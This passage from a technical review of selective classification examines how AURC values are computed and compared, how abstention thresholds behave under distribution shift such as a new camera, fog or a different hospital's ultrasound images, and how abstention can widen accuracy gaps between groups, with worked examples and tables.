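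A small synthetic experiment gives more direct support. It used simple classifiers trained on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. All three private versions misclassified the distant point, with more confidence as privacy became stronger. The ranking can therefore get worse without any change in accuracy, but this example concerns only one point.

### Five sources of the distance to the oracle

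E-AURC measures the total distance to the oracle curve but not what causes it. Rabanser and Papernot's upper limit on that distance, introduced earlier, has five terms.

| Term | What it measures | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the data | errors among accepted inputs that even the best possible classifier would make | repeated labelling, or losses that tolerate wrong labels |
| Limits of the network | how much worse the network is than that classifier on the accepted inputs | a larger network, or training on a larger network's outputs |
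| Ranking error | accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | ensembles, or scores that use internal features |
| Sampling noise | chance variation from a limited test set | more held-out data |
| Imperfect training and changed data | everything lost to incomplete optimisation or a shift in the inputs | adapting or reweighting the training data |

The sum of the five terms can be much larger than the actual distance to the oracle. In Chow's example of two overlapping classes, the noise term at full coverage is 12.5%, but the distance is zero, because every classifier meets its own oracle curve at full coverage. The terms therefore can't be read as shares of the distance.

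The formula printed for the network's limits also doesn't match its description. With two classes, it can give the largest possible value to a correct prediction on an unambiguous input. The sampling term is the same at every coverage, even though measured accuracy is less certain when the classifier answers fewer inputs.

The experiments are more useful as tests of individual causes. Rabanser and Papernot used artificial data in which two classes form interlocking crescents, at four noise levels, and fitted models ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. More overlap between the classes lowered the accuracy-coverage curve, and more flexible models came closer to the oracle. Their results on real images, described earlier, show the same patterns.

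They also propose testing for ranking error by training a second model to predict which of the network's answers are wrong. If the second model does this better than the network's own confidence, the ranking can still improve. In their experiments, only self-adaptive training and ensembles produced networks that could reliably predict their own errors.

### Areas that are not comparable

Published AURC values can differ because researchers calculate the area in different ways. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the curve at every possible number of answers, from one to all. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) joins the points with straight lines, starting at one answer, and divides the area by the width of the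 range. For the ten photographs, averaging the ten risks gives 0.086, while Albzour and Lam's method gives 0.084, or 0.076 without the division. These differences almost disappear on large test sets.

How results from several networks are combined can matter more. Albzour and Lam divided 917 cell images into five parts and tested a different network on each. The average AURC was 0.0045 for single networks and 0.0022 for two-network ensembles, a reduction of about half. When they pooled all the predictions before ranking them, the values were 0.0072 and 0.0020, a reduction of 72%. Pooling compares confidence scores from separately trained networks, and those scores may be on different scales. Sadib and colleagues avoided this problem by converting the scores to percentile ranks within each part before pooling.

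The ensemble also missed 14 abnormal cell images, compared with 10 for the single networks. AURC counts a missed abnormality and a false alarm equally, so it doesn't reflect the greater harm of missed abnormalities in cancer screening. In a related case, Sadib and colleagues found that two scores ranked errors better than their chosen one by both AURC and AUGRC, but no score was best on every outcome when used to decide which patients needed a biopsy.

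Leaving out part of the coverage range has the largest effect on AURC. *Knowing When Not to Answer* calculates AURC from the points reached by moving a threshold. In one test without the abstention step, every answer was wrong, so the selective risk was 100% at every coverage and the AURC should have been 1. The reported value is 0.843, which matches an area that starts at about 16% coverage.

The same study reports the error at 80% and 90% coverage for six language models. The table shows the results for three of them on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The full-coverage error is calculated from the published accuracy.

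| Model | AURC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 90% coverage | Error at full coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.389 | 46.3% | 45.1% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.444 | 59.0% | 57.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.429 | 61.9% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

Llama has a lower AURC than DeepSeek but a higher error at all three coverages. Its advantage must come from lower coverages, or from the two AURCs being computed over different coverage ranges.

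For all six models, abstaining on the least confident 10% or 20% of questions raised the error rate on this dataset. All six took their confidence scores from the same separate model, which compared claims with the evidence, so they may share the same weakness. The problem is not visible in the AURC, since every model's AURC is below its full-coverage error, which would normally indicate a useful ranking. But if the area for Flan-T5 also started at 16% coverage, a constant error rate of 44% would give an AURC of 0.37, lower than the 0.389 reported.

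## When the data change and when groups differ

The thresholds and guarantees so far assume that new images come from the same source as the held-out images. A new camera, bad weather or a different hospital can break that assumption. The share of images that score above the threshold (the realised coverage) may then change, and so may the error rate among those images (the selective risk).

Suppose a team picks a threshold of 0.70 on the softmax response for 80% coverage. Each column below covers 1,000 images.

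| Softmax response | Original images | New camera | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.95 | 600, 6 wrong | 600, 18 wrong | 300, 3 wrong |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 200, 10 wrong | 200, 30 wrong | 200, 10 wrong |
| Below 0.70 (abstains) | 200, 60 wrong | 200, 90 wrong | 500, 150 wrong |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Full-coverage error | 7.6% | 13.8% | 16.3% |

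With the new camera, coverage stays at 80% while selective risk triples, because the network makes more mistakes but its scores are as high as before. In fog, the network would make even more mistakes if it answered everything, but its scores fall too, so the classifier abstains on half the images and selective risk hardly changes. The team can measure coverage without labels, so it would soon notice the fog, but it would have to label some of the answers to notice the problem with the camera.

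### Ranking corrupted and unfamiliar images

Researchers often simulate changed data with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, copies of the test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts at five severity levels. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C to test networks trained to resist deliberately altered images. It points out that a method can improve accuracy on such images and still fail as a selective classifier if its ranking gets worse.

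On CIFAR-10-C, Rabanser and Papernot found that the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below its oracle as the image corruptions became more severe. The same happened on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system. They conclude that selective classifiers become confidently wrong on changed data. But the distance to the oracle also depends on accuracy, so the trend alone doesn't show how much the ranking worsened.

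Cattelan and Silva asked how much coverage a ResNet-50 must give up on changed images to regain the 80.8% accuracy it has on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They tested it on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The oracle column is calculated from their accuracies.

| Test images | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage needed, softmax response | Coverage needed, normalised largest logit | Coverage needed, oracle |
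| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 73% |

The scores still separate right answers from wrong ones on these images, so abstention can make up for the lost accuracy if the user accepts far fewer answers. But finding these coverages requires labels for the changed images. The experiment doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs would have made the classifier abstain often enough.

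In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) added images from classes the network had never seen. Every answer on such an image is wrong, because the right label isn't among the options. They proposed two confidence scores that use the logits directly. The confidence margin is z₁ − z₂, the gap between the two largest logits. The geometric margin first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the network's last layer, so it measures distances to class boundaries in feature space.

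Changing the temperature can alter the ranking by softmax response but not the ranking by either margin. As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax-response ranking approaches the ranking by confidence margin.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four overlapping classes in a plane. Softmax response rejected mainly points near the centre, where all four classes meet, while the geometric margin rejected points along all the borders. A point that crosses a border after a small shift usually ends up close to it, so the margin should catch many of the new mistakes. The margin did better after small random shifts, but after large ones it lost its advantage at high coverage. The comparison is probably biased towards the margin, because softmax response seems to have used logits at about 15% of the scale that would give the true class probabilities. At the correct scale, Chow's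 rule implies that softmax response would be the best possible score for the unshifted points.

Their main experiment used EVA, a large network with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. These are its selective risks in per cent, averaged over all coverages and over coverages up to 10%.

| Test images | Softmax response, all coverages | Confidence margin, all coverages | Softmax response, up to 10% | Confidence margin, up to 10% |
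| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary and unfamiliar | 12.6 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| All three | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

About a quarter of the images in the third row are unfamiliar. Softmax response gave some of them its highest scores, so its error rose again at the lowest coverages. The energy score, which was designed to detect unfamiliar images, did worse, averaging 27.3% error at coverages up to 10%. The last row resembles the second because 93% of its images are corrupted and fewer than 2% are unfamiliar.

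The margin's advantage over all coverages is about one percentage point in every row, including the first, so most of it is not due to changes in the data. EVA's softmax response already ranked ordinary photographs poorly. Cattelan and Silva had found that the same margin was much better than softmax response on EfficientNet-V2-XL but slightly worse on VGG16. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs partly from new locations, the margins also brought no clear gain, and softmax response had the lower error at coverages up to 10%.

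Liang and colleagues trained a SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it first on clean images, then on a mixture of clean images, corrupted images and CIFAR-100 images, which served as unfamiliar classes. In both tests, the selection head and the confidence margin performed about equally well, and both beat softmax response. The paper reports these results as curves, without numbers. Like Rabanser and Papernot, Liang and colleagues ranked the changed test images directly and left the choice of threshold to future work. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a threshold fixed on clean CIFAR-10 would keep error low on changed images.

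*Know When to Abstain* (2025) continues this work with scores based on likelihood ratios, and reports that they gave better risk-coverage curves than existing scores on two large image networks.

### A frozen threshold on new ultrasound images

A direct way to test a selective classifier on changed data is to fix its abstention threshold on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. Gogulapati named ShiftGuard with changed data in mind, but tested it only on clean CIFAR-10 and states that its error guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary changes in the data.

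Sadib and colleagues ran such a test on ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. They trained five networks on the TN5000 dataset and chose a rule with two steps. The system first sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much. Otherwise, it recommends a biopsy when the average probability of cancer is high, suggests no biopsy when it is low, and sends the image to the radiologist when it is in between. They then applied the system, unchanged, to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K. The table uses the setting meant to let 80% of images through the first step. The error rates among automatic suggestions are calculated from the published counts, with a biopsy for a benign nodule counted as an error.

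| | TN5000 | TN3K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant nodules | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Error rate if every image gets an answer | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Error rate among automatic suggestions | 4.7% | 36.6% |

Abstentions doubled, but the error rate among the remaining suggestions rose almost eightfold. On TN3K, the system was wrong slightly more often on the images it answered than it would have been if it had answered all of them. The difference is small enough to be chance, but abstaining clearly did not reduce the overall error rate.

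Abstaining did prevent the more dangerous mistake. The system would have called 42 malignant nodules benign if it had answered every case, but it sent all 42 to a radiologist. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the system suggested skipping a biopsy for only six images.

The share of biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules fell from 95.1% on TN5000 to 62.4% on TN3K. Part of this fall occurred because TN3K has more benign nodules, which create more chances for a false alarm. If the system had treated benign and malignant nodules as it did on TN5000, the share would still have fallen to about 83%. The rest reflects worse performance. The system recommended a biopsy for 10% of benign nodules on TN5000 and 22% on TN3K, even though it answered far fewer images on TN3K. The nodules were also marked differently in the two datasets, which affected how the images were cropped,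 so the drop isn't due only to a change of patients or equipment.

### Groups within one dataset

A threshold can also work well on average but badly for some inputs. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with one label. In CelebA, for example, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, and most of the blond people are women. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images.

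Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. But on CelebA, accuracy fell for the worst group, which tends to be blond men. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related, every group improved, but by different amounts. When average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

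The explanation uses a quantity that Jones and colleagues also call the margin, though it differs from the margins above. It equals the confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. If F(t) is the share of a group's inputs with a margin of at most t, a classifier with threshold τ has an accuracy on that group of

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The numerator counts right answers above the threshold, and F(−τ) counts wrong ones. Jones and colleagues consider symmetric distributions in which the logarithm of F is concave below the mean, as it is for the normal distribution. They prove that, for these distributions, raising the threshold always improves the group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more, and always worsens it otherwise.

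With two classes, predictions at the very lowest confidence are no better than chance, so the marginal error rate on the first answers the classifier withholds is about 50% in any group. Withholding them lowers a group's error rate only if that rate was below 50% to begin with.

In the following example, the margins of three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.3. On the confidence scale that Jones and colleagues use for two classes, a threshold of 1 corresponds to a softmax response of 0.88.

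| Group | Share of inputs | Full-coverage error | Coverage at threshold 1 | Selective risk at threshold 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 90% | 6.7% | 70% | 0.9% |
| Small | 8% | 30.9% | 38% | 17.8% |
| Smallest | 2% | 61.8% | 34% | 71.4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 9.7% | 66% | 2.4% |

Overall error falls by three quarters, which hides a rise from 62% to 71% in the smallest group. The small group's error falls by less than half, while the large group's falls by a factor of more than seven. At this threshold, the classifier still gives 22% of its wrong answers in the small group, compared with 9% in the large one.

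To judge whether abstention itself is unfair to a group, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse than this for the worst group. Suppose the worst group's accuracy is above 50%. To match the hypothetical classifier at every threshold, a real one must satisfy

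f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ e_others / e_worst

where f(0) is the density of a group's inputs at zero confidence and e is its full-coverage error. In other words, the first abstentions must remove at least as large a share of the worst group's errors as of everyone else's. If the example had only the large and small groups, the left side would be 0.37 and the right side 0.22, so the condition would fail. The larger the initial gap in error, the harder it is to meet.

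### Answering mostly the easy classes

Classes are groups too, and the CIFAR-10 error rates in the earlier tables pool all ten. Suppose a classifier answers 95% of the test images in eight classes, with an error rate of 0.5%, but only 20% of the cats and dogs, with an error rate of 10%. It then gets 38 wrong out of 7,600 answers in the eight classes, and 40 wrong out of 400 on cats and dogs. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is just under 1%, which would look good in any of those tables. The thyroid study gives real figures. The coverages and the last column below are calculated from the counts that Sadib and colleagues published for TN5000.

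| True class | Coverage | Error if every image gets an answer | Error among automatic suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant | 80% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Benign | 40% | 26.4% | 25.6% |

Malignant nodules received 83% of the automatic suggestions. Abstention cut the error rate for malignant nodules by a factor of ten but hardly changed it for benign ones, although the system abstained on 60% of them. The overall error rate therefore fell from 11.2% to 4.7% partly because the system answered fewer benign cases and partly because it selected better among malignant ones. This difference between the groups may be acceptable when a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but the overall error rate doesn't show it.

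### New thresholds, group thresholds and training

The easiest response to changed data is to choose a new threshold from fresh images. If the aim is to restore coverage, the images need no labels, but the new threshold can raise selective risk. In the fog example, returning to 80% coverage means answering 300 of the 500 images that the classifier had rejected. If mistakes are spread evenly among those 500, selective risk rises from 2.6% to about 13%. With the new camera, coverage is already 80%, so the threshold wouldn't change.

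Restoring the error rate requires choosing a new threshold with fresh labels, and a suitable threshold may not exist. With the new camera, even images scoring above 0.95 have an error rate of 3%, so a threshold that meets a 2% limit would have to be higher than 0.95. Sadib and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds at each hospital but did not test this. They tried five settings, all chosen on TN5000. On TN3K, 23% to 38% of the biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules, depending on the setting. The target was at most 5%.

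A separate threshold for each group can even out coverage or error, but usually not both. In the example with three groups, a lower threshold would raise the small group's coverage to 70%, like the large group's, but its error would then be 25%. Cutting its error to 5% would mean answering fewer than 2% of its inputs. No threshold helps the smallest group, because every increase in the threshold raises its error. Setting group thresholds for an error target also requires labelled data from every group, and applying them requires knowing each input's group when the classifier is in use. Jones and colleagues assume that the classifier doesn't have this information, which rules out group thresholds.

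They tested a change in training instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

L = max over groups g of E[ℓ | g]

This made full-coverage accuracy much more similar across groups. Their margin distributions also became more alike, although the method isn't designed to do that. With these networks, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as for the hypothetical classifier that ignores groups. Small gaps remained on a dataset of bird photographs and one of chest X-rays.

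There were exceptions at low coverage. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped for two groups when average coverage was about 20%. By then, the classifier was answering fewer than 1% of the inputs in those groups, and 17 of the 20 highest-confidence examples had wrong labels.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so somebody must know in advance which groups are at risk. Jones and colleagues also judged it by accuracy alone. They left open how to account for unequal coverage, which matters if people in one group have to wait for a human decision more often than people in other groups.
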